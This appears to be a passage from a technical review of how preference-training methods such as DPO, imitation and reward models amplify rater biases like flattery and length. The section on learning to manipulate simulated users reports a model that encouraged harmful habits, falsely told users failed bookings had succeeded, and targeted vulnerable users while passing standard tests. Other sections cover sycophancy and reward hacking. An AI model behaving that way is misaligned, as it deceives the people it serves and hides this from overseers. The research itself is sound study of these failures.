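In their experiments, the benefit of training against rejected answers depended on how unusual the desired answers were for the reference model. When the task was to write the shortest possible answer, which the reference model rarely did, DPO shortened answers far more than imitating the preferred ones did. When the target was the dataset's average length, the methods performed about equally well. In a toy problem, adding a term that lowered the probability of losing answers made best-of-N imitation perform as well as IPO. In a simpler toy problem with one-token answers, best-of-N beat IPO when the target was already common.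 None of these tests involved a rater bias, but the pattern suggests that contrastive training would outpace imitation most when raters favour something the model seldom does.

Probability taken from the rejected answer doesn't have to go to the chosen one. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-ratios, so it improves if the chosen answer's log-ratio falls to −2 while the rejected answer's falls to −10, a gap of 8. The chosen answer is then only 14% as likely as it was before training. This drop in the chosen answer's probability is called *likelihood displacement*.

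When Tajwar and colleagues trained Pythia-1.4B, a small model, with a contrastive objective on AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions and answers, both chosen and rejected answers became less likely. With the larger Mistral-7B and the UltraFeedback dataset, chosen answers became more likely and rejected ones less likely. They attribute the difference to model size and to the greater contrast between UltraFeedback's answers, some of which come from much stronger models than others. Imitation made both kinds of answer more likely, although it trained only on the chosen ones.

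In the toy problem, the missing probability went to answers outside the dataset. This makes bias harder to predict, because answers that no rater has seen could be more or less biased than the chosen ones.

### Weak answers that improve a stronger model

If DPO learns from differences, the chosen answer only has to be better than the rejected one, not good in itself. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) call this *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. Their simplest test used the number of bold section headings in an answer, which has nothing to do with quality. They took Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer, and trained it on answers with fixed numbers of headings.

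| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitation of answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| Imitation of answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Imitation of answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

The log-linear formulas predict whether each method increases or reduces the number of headings. Imitation reduces it because the chosen answers have 3 headings and the model usually writes 5.9, while DPO increases it because the rejected answers have only 2. DPO amplified the one-heading difference between chosen and rejected answers so much that the model turned nearly every word into a heading and ended up with 27 times as many headings as the chosen answers had.

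Every pair favoured more headings, so this is the unanimous case, in which DPO has no finite optimum. The result doesn't show how DPO would behave if some pairs favoured fewer. The model that imitated answers with 9 headings didn't match them either. It wrote almost 25, which the ideal account of imitation does not predict.

The same researchers found that a difference in quality could also carry over to the trained model. They removed all answers from UltraFeedback written by models about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better, then trained two Llama models on the rest. The scores below are averages over eight benchmarks.

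| Model | Before | Imitation of chosen answers | DPO on the same pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

Imitating weaker models made both Llamas worse, but DPO improved them slightly. In another test, training the 8B model to prefer its own answers to the 3B model's raised its score from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to imitate its own answers lowered the score to 62.7, and reversing the pairs lowered it to 63.2.

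The gains from DPO in these tests were small, but the method also worked in a full training pipeline. Geng and colleagues started from the supervised version of Tülu 3, an open 8B model, and used a 3B model's answers as the chosen responses and a 1.5B model's as the rejected ones. The resulting model matched the finished Tülu 3 on average across 11 benchmarks. Tülu 3's developers had used answers from models as large as 72B and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to judge them.

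Two weak models from the same family share many faults. When their answers are contrasted, those faults mostly cancel, leaving whatever the larger model does better. Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression, where the difference between two misleading teachers can still point in the right direction. The argument holds only if quality makes up a large part of the difference between the two models.

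### When style gives the label away

Two models also differ in their habits. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how much those habits reveal. Suppose one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected answer, and they use some irrelevant feature at rates p⁺ and p⁻. Someone who looks only at that feature can guess which answer is the chosen one with accuracy

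½ + ½ · |p⁺ − p⁻|

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of answers and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points alone identify the chosen answer 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this. If the larger model uses more bullet points in maths answers and fewer in coding answers, the differences may cancel in the overall average, but a model trained on these pairs can distinguish maths from code and learn both habits.

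The differences in real data were large. Answers by Qwen3-4B were longer than those by Qwen3-0.6B in 82% of pairs, compared with 55% in a dataset where an AI judge had ranked answers from many models. Some pairs of OLMo 2 models wrote answers of almost the same length but formatted them differently. On grade-school maths problems, a classifier given only formatting features separated chosen from rejected answers with an AUROC of 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another. AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly selected chosen answer above a randomly selected rejected one, so guessing would score 50%.

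Models trained on data from a single pair of generators ranked the training pairs much more accurately than models trained on the judged data, but their benchmark scores improved less. For a 1B OLMo 2 model, the judged data raised the average score by 4.8 points, while single-pair data lowered it by 0.1 on average. Unjudged data drawn from nine models gave better results than the average single-pair dataset for three of the four models tested, but much worse results than the judged data.

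This fits the idea that the models learned style instead of quality, but doesn't prove it. Curci and colleagues did not remove the stylistic differences and retrain, and the judge may have helped simply by ranking answers better. Their results are also hard to reconcile with the Tülu result. The two studies used different prompts and generators and trained mostly different models, so the success of delta learning may depend heavily on the pair of generators chosen.

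Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that a more troubling habit, abandoning correct answers when challenged, spreads the same way. They asked models factual questions they could answer correctly, objected with lines such as "Are you sure?", and counted how often the models switched to a wrong answer. OLMo-3-7B switched 12% of the time before its DPO stage and 32% afterwards.

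About half of that stage's data came from delta learning, with Qwen3-32B writing the chosen answers and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones. The 32B model gave in 22.5 times as often as the 0.6B model. A model trained on this half alone gave in 35% of the time, and swapping the chosen and rejected answers reduced that rate to 0.6%. Across 15 models trained on answers from different pairs of generators, the log ratio of the two generators' rates explained 76% of the variance in the trained model's rate.

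The training data contained almost no examples resembling the behaviour. Only 4% of the examples were multi-turn conversations, and an AI judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. The definition of amplification requires counting a biased feature in the chosen answers, and that count would not have revealed this bias.

When Blank and colleagues also trained the same starting model to imitate the chosen answers alone, the rate rose less than half as much as under DPO. Six other contrastive objectives, including KTO, raised it at least as much as DPO did. (They label one of these IPO, but the paper they cite for it is not the source of the IPO described earlier.) This is direct evidence that rejected answers can strengthen an unwanted behaviour. However, the methods weren't compared at equal quality gain, and imitation may simply have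 changed the model less overall.

A contrastive loss did not always have this effect. Tülu 3's original DPO stage, which used answers a judge had picked from many models, slightly reduced sycophancy. When Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with ones from the two Qwen models and reran DPO, sycophancy rose to more than double its level before DPO.

### How an irrelevant feature gets its weight

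*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much DPO comes to rely on a *spurious* feature, one that correlates with raters' choices but doesn't make an answer better. The calculation uses the log-linear model and assumes that score differences stay small.

Let q be the chosen answer's lead in quality over the rejected answer and ℓ its lead in length. Both can be negative. At the first step, the weight on length moves in proportion to the average lead, E[ℓ], so DPO starts learning length immediately if chosen answers are longer on average. Where it settles also depends on how length and quality vary together. With one feature of each kind, their matrix formula for the change in the weight on length reduces to

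θ_ℓ = (2/β) · ( E[q²]·E[ℓ] − E[qℓ]·E[q] ) / ( E[q²]·E[ℓ²] − E[qℓ]² )

The first term in the numerator comes from the average difference in length. The second, which Moya and colleagues call leakage, comes from the association between length and quality. The table shows three cases in which the average lead in quality is 0.5 and both E[q²] and E[ℓ²] are 1.

| Situation | E[ℓ] | E[qℓ] | β · θ_ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|
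| Chosen answers are longer, regardless of their lead in quality | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.30 |
| Chosen answers are longer only in proportion to their lead in quality | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Chosen answers are no longer on average, but length and quality go together | 0 | 0.4 | −0.48 |

The first row shows a rater bias towards length. With β at 0.1, a value of 0.30 means that each extra unit of length makes an answer about 20 (e³) times as likely relative to the reference model. In the third row, leakage works against length and the model learns to prefer shorter answers.

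The second row describes raters who care only about quality, when better answers tend to be longer. The two terms cancel, so after full training the model puts no extra weight on length itself. But the first step raises that weight, so stopping early leaves a preference for length that the raters never had. The cancellation also depends on the model recognising quality accurately. If it can do so only roughly, length keeps some positive weight as a stand-in for quality.

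These averages depend on the data source, so adding more pairs from the same source does not change the result. Moya and colleagues tested this prediction outside the log-linear model by training a language model to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, but irrelevant details such as building age and lobby size correlated with quality in the training data. The model picked the better hotel 92% of the time on data like the training data, 74% when the irrelevant details no longer correlated with quality, and 64% when the correlation was reversed.

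Their analysis doesn't cover imitation, which in the same log-linear model would only bring the average length to that of the chosen answers.

### What dropping the rejected answers gains and loses

When the chosen answers are worse than what the model already writes, as in the experiments with weakened UltraFeedback data, imitation loses nearly all the useful information. When they are much better, imitation may be enough. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) studied code completion, where small models often call functions that don't exist. The chosen answers were lines that developers had written, and the rejected answers were plausible mistakes that stronger models had made up. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 100,000 of the chosen lines alone raised its exact-match rate on a benchmark of such errors by 18.8 points and improved its results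 on two general code-completion benchmarks. A 3B version gained 12.8 points but became slightly worse at general completion.

Real code is an unusually reliable target for imitation, whereas the chat answer a rater likes best may be only slightly better than the others, or no better.

Training against the rejected answer can hurt more than it helps for such close pairs. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that about half of UltraFeedback's pairs had scores less than one point apart. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on three sets of 5,000 pairs, and the model performed worse when the scores within pairs were closer. They suspect likelihood displacement, because when two answers are nearly identical, DPO has to learn mostly from small and possibly accidental differences.

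The close pairs were still useful for imitation. Running DPO on the clearer pairs and then imitating the chosen answers from the closest ones gave better results than DPO alone. Pang and colleagues suggest that the imitation stage also countered a drift towards long answers, citing a higher win rate on a benchmark that adjusts for length. This evidence is indirect, since better answers could also raise the win rate.

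Rejected answers can also be correct. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) first trained a model on documents containing new facts, then used DPO to help it recall those facts. The chosen answers were reference answers, and the rejected ones were the model's own attempts. About two thirds of those attempts had the facts right and differed from the reference only in wording, length or format. DPO still trained the model against them, and accuracy did not improve. Accuracy improved when the researchers reversed the labels on the correct attempts and weighted them so that the stylistic differences cancelled out.

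## Does imitation also amplify bias when selection is repeated?

In the flattery example, one round of imitating pair winners raised the model's share of flattering answers from 50% to 55%. Developers can repeat the process by having the fine-tuned model write new answers, asking the same raters to pick again, and fine-tuning on the new picks. The second round starts at 55%, so 30.25% of pairs contain two flattering answers and 49.5% are mixed. Raters pick the flattering answer in 60% of mixed pairs, so the winners are flattering in 30.25% + 0.6 × 49.5%, or 60.0%, of all pairs. The share reaches 64.8% after the third round and 89% after the tenth.

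No single round amplifies bias under the definition used so far. But the third model's rate is about 10 points above the 55% in the raters' first-round picks, even though the raters' bias never changed. Those first-round picks are the fair baseline for a repeated process.

### Ten rounds of imitation can equal one strong round of RL

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out the general case. In each round the current model π_t produces K answers, and a person picks one with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the answer's score. This extends the Bradley–Terry model from two answers to K. The next model copies the picks perfectly, so

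π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · H(y)

H(y) = average of K · e^{r(y)} / ( e^{r(y)} + the sum of e^{r} over K − 1 rival answers )

The average is over rival answers drawn from the current model. H(y) is above 1 for answers that win more than an equal share of comparisons. It cannot exceed K, which is why the limit for pairs (K = 2) is a doubling.

When K is very large, the rivals' scores average out and H(y) becomes e^{r(y)} divided by the model's average of e^r. Each round therefore multiplies an answer's probability by the exponential of its score and rescales. In the example, flattering answers score 0.405 points higher, and e^{0.405} is 1.5, so the odds of flattery grow by half every round. After ten rounds the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the model flatters 98.3% of the time. Reward-model RL with β = 0.1 gives the same figure. In general, t rounds of this kind of imitation produce the same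 model as reward-model RL with β = 1/t, even though the imitation never trains against rejected answers.

The person choosing here is noisy and sometimes picks a lower-scored answer. Best-of-N always picks the highest-scored answer, so flattery increases much faster. Copying the best of four raised flattery to 93.75% in one round, and a second round would raise it above 99.99%.

Ferbach and colleagues also proved that repeated selection converges to the original model restricted to its top-scoring answers. The average of e^r rises every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, so it stops rising only when all the remaining answers have the same score. The share of flattering answers therefore approaches 100% whether raters prefer flattery 60% or 51% of the time. Reaching 90% takes about 11 rounds of pairwise selection in the first case and 110 in the second.

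They tested this on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. Selecting pictures that a classifier thought were airplanes drove the generator towards producing only airplanes. Selecting pictures the classifier was confident about, whatever their class, also made the classes increasingly uneven over ten rounds. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

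Repetition also raises quality, so the comparison at equal quality still matters. In the earlier case, where raters prefer good answers 80% of the time and flattering ones 60% of the time, repeated imitation with very many candidates gives exactly DPO's trade-off because it reaches the same models. With only two candidates per round, it does slightly better. Four rounds give 94% good answers and 66% flattering ones, compared with about 69% flattering for DPO at that quality and 74% for copying the best of four once. Later rounds add more flattery with little gain in quality. By the tenth, 87% of answers flatter and almost all are good, but nearly all were already good several rounds earlier.

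### Rerunning DPO and IPO

Contrastive training can run in the same loop. Developers can then keep the original reference model or replace it each round with the latest one, a choice that barely matters in a single round but becomes decisive when training is repeated. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) analysed both options, and blends of the two, for IPO and DPO.

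In the flattery example, one round of DPO multiplies the reference model's odds of flattery by 1.5^{1/β}. If the reference model stays fixed, a second round on fresh samples ends at the same odds as the first. If each round's model becomes the next round's reference, every round multiplies the odds by that factor again. The table uses β = 1.

| Rounds | Imitating pair winners | Imitating picks from very many candidates | DPO, reference replaced | DPO, reference fixed |
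|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 77.1% | 77.1% | 60% |
| 10 | 89.0% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 60% |

IPO behaves the same way, even though its bounded target limits how much the model can change in any one round. With τ at 0.1 and a fixed reference model, flattery stays at 73%. When the reference is replaced each round, flattery rises to 73%, 88% and then 95% over three rounds. Chen and colleagues prove that full replacement drives the model to a single top answer whenever raters' preferences are consistent enough to rank the answers (roughly, when the better of two answers also does better against every other answer).

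Partially replacing the reference with the latest model prevents total collapse, but the result can still be extreme. If the reference is weighted half towards the latest model, IPO in this example settles at 88%. If it is weighted nine tenths, IPO settles above 99.99%. So a proof that a training loop converges doesn't show that the bias stays small.

When raters' preferences are circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, the model can keep rotating between favourites without settling on one. In the three-answer case that Chen and colleagues worked through, full replacement always produces this rotation. They then ran their update equations on preferences built from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, using 4,924 consistent sets of four answers and 118 circular ones. More replacement and stronger updates produced more collapse in the consistent sets and more oscillation in the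 circular ones. These were calculations on four-answer problems and did not involve a language model.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 and Llama 3 models a trait, such as superstitious optimism or sycophancy, and then trained each generation on its predecessor's outputs. Imitation rarely strengthened the trait. When the models wrote free-form documents, the trait grew by at least 15 points out of 100 in only 12 of 270 runs. In one case, optimism grew over the generations, but it decayed instead when the researchers added two examples to the 24 that had instilled the trait, and none of ten reruns with new random seeds reproduced the original growth.

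DPO reliably strengthened traits when each cycle continued from the previous cycle's model. Restarting every cycle from the initial model mostly removed the effect. The starting checkpoint also served as the reference model, so the reference was replaced each cycle in the first setup and stayed fixed in the second. The theory predicts this difference in results.

The experiment changed the selection, the starting point and the loss together, so these results don't show that imitation is safe and DPO isn't. The imitation runs copied *all* of the model's outputs, with no rater picking among them. Without selection, H(y) is 1 for every answer, so the theory also predicts no drift. The main DPO runs marked the latest model's answers as chosen and the initial model's as rejected, which amounts to a unanimous vote for the trait. The main imitation runs also restarted from the initial model each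 time. Only the comparison between the two kinds of DPO run isolates one of the three changes.

Two older studies show bias increasing over repeated rounds of training with the same loss. In *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), a reward model labelled fresh samples from a Llama-3-8B model in several rounds of DPO. After the first round, on 20,000 pairs, the model was about as biased towards certain formats as one trained on 60,000 pairs from a fixed dataset, and later rounds made it clearly more biased. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), three rounds of DPO without a length penalty produced answers nearly three times as long as GPT-4's. Retraining the reward model between rounds can add to the problem. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that training pushes the model towards answers the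 reward model overrates, and that the resulting feedback can reinforce those errors.

### What keeps the loop from running away

The best-supported remedy is to keep mixing in data from outside the loop. If half of each round's training data are answers from the original model and half are new picks from pairs, flattery levels off at 55%. If 90% are new picks, it levels off at 79%. This works only if the outside data are less biased than the picks, which is doubtful for web text that people have already filtered.

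Ferbach and colleagues prove a limit on the drift when the ratio of picked to outside data is below 1/(K − 1). For pairs, this means that picks make up less than half of the data. The limit is loose. When picks are a third of the data, it allows a KL divergence of 0.69, which in this example corresponds to 100% flattery, while the direct calculation gives 52.5%. In their image experiment, the ten classes stayed roughly even when picks were a third of the data.

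Raters' tastes may also change as they get used to a model's outputs. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let preferences drift towards whatever the model currently produces. Without outside data, any kind of output with a large enough initial advantage takes over, and people come to prefer it. In their main image experiment, when simulated users began by favouring airplanes, the share of airplane pictures rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When users began by favouring cats, cat pictures took over instead. Preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output each round, so most of this effect probably came from ordinary selection rather than changing tastes.

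When real pictures made up 90% of the training data, the classes ended nearly even for both groups of users. At 50%, four classes that the researchers tracked fell to between 6% and 8% each. Their proof guarantees a single stable outcome only if users' picks make up a small enough share of the data, which at this experiment's settings means less than one part in a billion. Because the proof uses worst-case constants, as the researchers note, the useful threshold has to come from experiments.

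Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) report in *When and How Human Curation Backfires* that outside data also stabilise groups of models that train on one another's outputs. They find that when a model trains alone, more human selection always brings its outputs closer to what users reward. When models exchange data, however, more selection for one model can leave it further from what its users want, because its changed outputs alter the other model, whose outputs the first then trains on. A developer whose model exchanges data this way can't predict the size of a bias from their own raters alone.

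Disagreement between raters can also help prevent collapse. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) study a loop in which two groups with different tastes take turns at random picking from the model's outputs. They prove that if there are many candidates and the tastes differ strongly enough, the model can settle on a lasting mixture of both groups' favourites without outside data.

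The amount of flattery the model settles at depends heavily on the number of candidates. Suppose 60% of raters always pick a flattering answer when they see one, and 40% always pick a plain one. Under the same selection rule, the model settles at 60% flattery with very many candidates, 68% with four, 80% with three and 100% with two. It reaches 100% with two because the flattering answer still wins 60% of mixed pairs, as it would if every rater chose the flattering answer in 60% of them. Pairwise labels pooled across raters don't distinguish these two cases, so a minority that always objects to flattery gives no protection in the most common kind of preference data.

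Selection can also counter a bias when the score penalises it. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use rejection sampling this way in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* to remedy bias that builds up over repeated training.

### Learning to manipulate simulated users

The theory above describes how the frequencies of a fixed set of answers change, but a language model can also find new ways of pleasing its raters. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when some of those ways are harmful, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and had other language models play the users. In each round, the model held conversations, the simulated users rated them, and the researchers trained the model with KTO, using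 the best-rated conversations as desirable examples and the worst-rated as undesirable.

The users were *gameable*, meaning that harmful behaviour could win their approval. Some wanted encouragement to drink, steal or stop working. Others asked for a flight or a hotel room and could not see that the booking tool had failed. Within a few rounds the model was encouraging the first group and telling users in the second that their bookings had gone through. It also learned to agree with users' political views, however extreme.

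In a version of the therapy conversations where only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved well with everyone else. Because it could treat each kind of user separately, the other 98% of ratings did little to discourage what it did with the 2%. Such a small share of biased raters would hardly matter if the model gave everyone the same answer. The protection that Falahati and colleagues describe would fail for the same reason, since it needs raters with different tastes to judge answers to the same prompts. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, and with 2% gameable users they showed no difference from the original model.

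Adding general safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. This is not a direct test of the outside-data remedy. In the theory, the outside data show how the original model answers the *same* prompts, while safety data about other situations do little to keep the model's answers to gameable users close to the original ones. Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, though in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of making them.

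The main experiments all used KTO, which is contrastive, so they don't show whether imitation would have done the same. An appendix describes earlier runs that repeatedly imitated top-rated outputs, in the same environments and with the same kind of feedback. These runs used *expert iteration*, in which the researchers fine-tuned the model only on the best-rated conversations and repeated the process. They report that it "led to similar results" but converged more slowly and less reliably, so they switched to KTO.

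Repeated imitation was therefore enough to produce manipulation without any training against low-rated conversations. The appendix gives no figures for these runs, so it is unclear whether KTO produced more manipulation for the same gain in user approval or only reached the same behaviour in fewer rounds.

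## Does a separate reward model dampen or magnify rater errors?

In the manipulation experiments, simulated users could rate every new conversation. Human raters are too slow for that, so the language model usually learns from a reward model that predicts what they like. The reward model's predictions are more consistent than the raters' own ratings, but they can also be wrong in ways the raters weren't.

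### Averaging out noise, sharpening a lean

In the earlier case, raters prefer good answers to poor ones 80% of the time and flattering answers to plain ones 60% of the time. When they compare a good plain answer with a poor flattering one, they pick the wrong one 27% of the time. A reward model trained on many of these raters' comparisons learns to give 1.39 points for quality and 0.41 for flattery, so it always ranks the good plain answer first. If developers use it to relabel all the pairs, the winners match those of best-of-2 in the earlier table, with more good answers than the raters picked but also more flattering ones. Relabelling corrects the cases in which flattery beat quality, but when two answers are equal in quality and only one is flattering, the flattering one now wins every time instead of 60% of the time.

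Averaging doesn't require a separate reward model, because DPO fits the same kind of scores inside the language model. A separate model adds the ability to score answers that nobody has rated.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, tested how well averaging works when labels are inconsistent. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and trained much smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. In the noisy version, they drew each label at random from the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of the labels contradicted the large model's ranking. No answer appeared in more than one pair, so the small models could average out mistakes only across similar answers. Selecting answers by the small models' scores still improved quality, as measured by the large model, and the improvement grew with the amount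 of data much as it did with clean labels.

Extra labels helped here because the noise was centred on the large model's scores. If raters add 0.41 points for flattery, extra labels only give a more precise estimate of that bias.

### How a weak cue becomes a rule

A reward model can also rely on superficial features more than people do. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested this for length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o write an answer, rewrite it to add more of the feature, and then rewrite the result to take the feature out again. They compared the two rewritten versions, so that side effects of rewriting would not look like effects of the feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority verdict counted. (For vagueness, where the questions were about language-processing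 research, the judges were the researchers themselves.)

The study has two main measures. *Skew* is how often a reward model gives the higher score to the version with more of the feature, and *miscalibration* is how often its choice differs from the human majority's. Averaged over four open reward models, the skew towards longer answers was 60.1%, while people preferred them 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The reward models did not favour flattery more often than people did.

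Miscalibration averaged 39.4% over the five features and exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness. The jargon result is worse than random picking. Reward models that chose the jargon-heavy version at random 47.5% of the time would have disagreed with people in about 49% of cases.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated how well the features predicted which answer won, on a scale from −1 (the answer with more of the feature always loses) to +1 (it always wins). The average correlation was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. Both figures come from the rewritten pairs, so the original training labels could still have been biased. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, when only one answer was a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the reward models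 may have amplified such slight preferences.

The evidence for amplification is weaker than the two correlations make it look. The reward models preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time, well above the 65.5% in the training labels, but people who saw the rewritten pairs preferred structure just as often. Other differences between the answers in the training data may have hidden a strong taste for lists. The reward models preferred jargon 47.5% of the time, below the 54.4% in the training labels. They disagreed with people mainly because the people in this study disliked jargon far more than the training labels would suggest. Skew also measures only which answer scores higher, so a reward model that gives a tiny bonus for length could have a skew of 100%.

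Experiments that deliberately add biased examples give clearer evidence. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, trained on a mixture of clean and format-biased data, preferred answers with bold text 89.0% of the time and answers with lists 92.5% of the time. An unbiased model would be close to 50% on both. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that biased examples making up less than 1% of the data were enough to shift a reward model significantly.

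*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. An apology is appropriate after a mistake, but training on these scores also rewards apologies when there was no mistake.

### When the learned score rises and quality falls

*Overoptimisation* is what happens when training keeps raising the learned score while true quality stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by letting a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model define true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised a language model against those, and checked the results with the gold model. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b as constants fitted to the data, the gains in gold score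 followed two formulas:

best-of-N: d · (a − b·d)

reward-model RL: d · (a − b·log d)

Under best-of-N, quality peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. With a larger b, the reward model's errors start to lower quality at a smaller distance, and b was smaller for larger reward models.

RL moved the language model much further than best-of-N for the same gain, and Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard different methods optimise. At equal learned scores, RL and best-of-N looked much more alike, though RL eventually reached a slightly higher gold score. Adding a KL penalty to RL affected the gold score about as much as stopping early, but they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

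Random error in the scores can't explain the fall in quality. Suppose a learned score is the true score plus independent noise with a third of the true score's variance, and both are normally distributed. Each point gained in the learned score then raises the true score by three quarters of a point on average, so quality keeps rising. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall to cues that stop predicting quality outside the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better among those the raters saw, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

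The gold model's labels were correct by construction, so all the errors in this experiment came from the smaller reward models. If human raters shared a taste for flattery, that taste would be part of the gold score, and more flattery would count as an improvement. Overoptimisation therefore adds error on top of rater bias.

Overoptimization can occur even without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, a contrastive method that stops widening the gap between the two answers once it reaches a set margin. As the KL divergence grew, GPT-4's ratings of the summaries rose and then fell under all three methods. Models with weak regularisation performed best after training on only a quarter of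 the data. IPO was less prone to the decline, and the largest model trained with it showed little or none.

The same study found that answer length explained more of the variation in log-ratios in weaker models and in models held closer to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model relies on simple features when its capacity is limited or it can't move far from the reference. A small reward model may well do the same.

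Until recently, nobody had a good rule for how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad and colleagues derived one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence allowed, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) )

Once K passes about log M, the labels contain too little information for further optimisation to help, and optimising further may exploit errors. Ten times as many comparisons raise log M by only 2.3. Going from 600 to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by about 40%.

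The formula explained about 95% or more of the variation in peak quality in all ten settings that Aouad and colleagues tried, though a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest reward model. The settings covered three sizes of reward model, clean and noisy labels, and two ways of optimising (best-of-N and an idealised version of RL that reweights answers sampled from the reference model). The researchers did not train the language model itself, so they could not test what happens when training produces new kinds of answers.

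Actual RL can make this worse. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied models that handle both images and text, and compared the learned reward with a stricter check. In several setups, exploitative answers were more common among those whose learned score RL had raised than among answers in general. In those setups, RL had created new failures rather than only preserving existing ones.

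A more accurate reward model doesn't always help either. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, but can produce worse results in RL than a less accurate one. RL depends on the distances between scores as well as their order. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on new human feedback between rounds slows overoptimisation, but the gains shrink with each round.

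### Answers that no rater has seen

Likelihood displacement can shift probability to answers that are outside the dataset and so don't enter DPO's loss. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, analyse this in terms of *coverage*, or how well the reference model's answers include those that a trained model might give. They measure it by the maximum of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over all answers. To guarantee a good result, DPO and IPO need a limit on this ratio for every possible trained model, while reward-model RL needs one only for models within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

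Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B and never gives C. DPO learns scores for A and B that are both 0.01 points too low. The gap between them is still correct, so the loss doesn't change. But with β at 0.1, both log-ratios are 0.1 too low, so A and B together keep only 90.5% of the probability. The other 9.5% goes to C, which no rater has seen. The KL divergence from the reference model is then infinite, even though DPO's loss is derived from an objective that penalises KL divergence.

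Contradictory labels can also let a model shift probability to an answer outside the comparison, as Rafailov and colleagues show. If one rater prefers A to B and another prefers B to A, DPO's loss is lowest when A and B have equal log-ratios. A model that gives each of them half the time meets that condition, but so does one that almost always gives a third answer, C. Imitation discourages this shift because its loss rises whenever the chosen answers lose probability.

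Reward-model RL computes its KL penalty on answers that the language model writes during training. If the model starts giving C, that answer appears in the samples and the penalty discourages it. Song and colleagues prove that if the reward model's scores all lie between −R and R, the KL divergence can't exceed 2R/β. This bound is loose, since scores between −5 and 5 with a β of 0.1 would allow a divergence of 100. Real language models also give every text at least a tiny probability, so their coverage ratios are finite, though they can be enormous.

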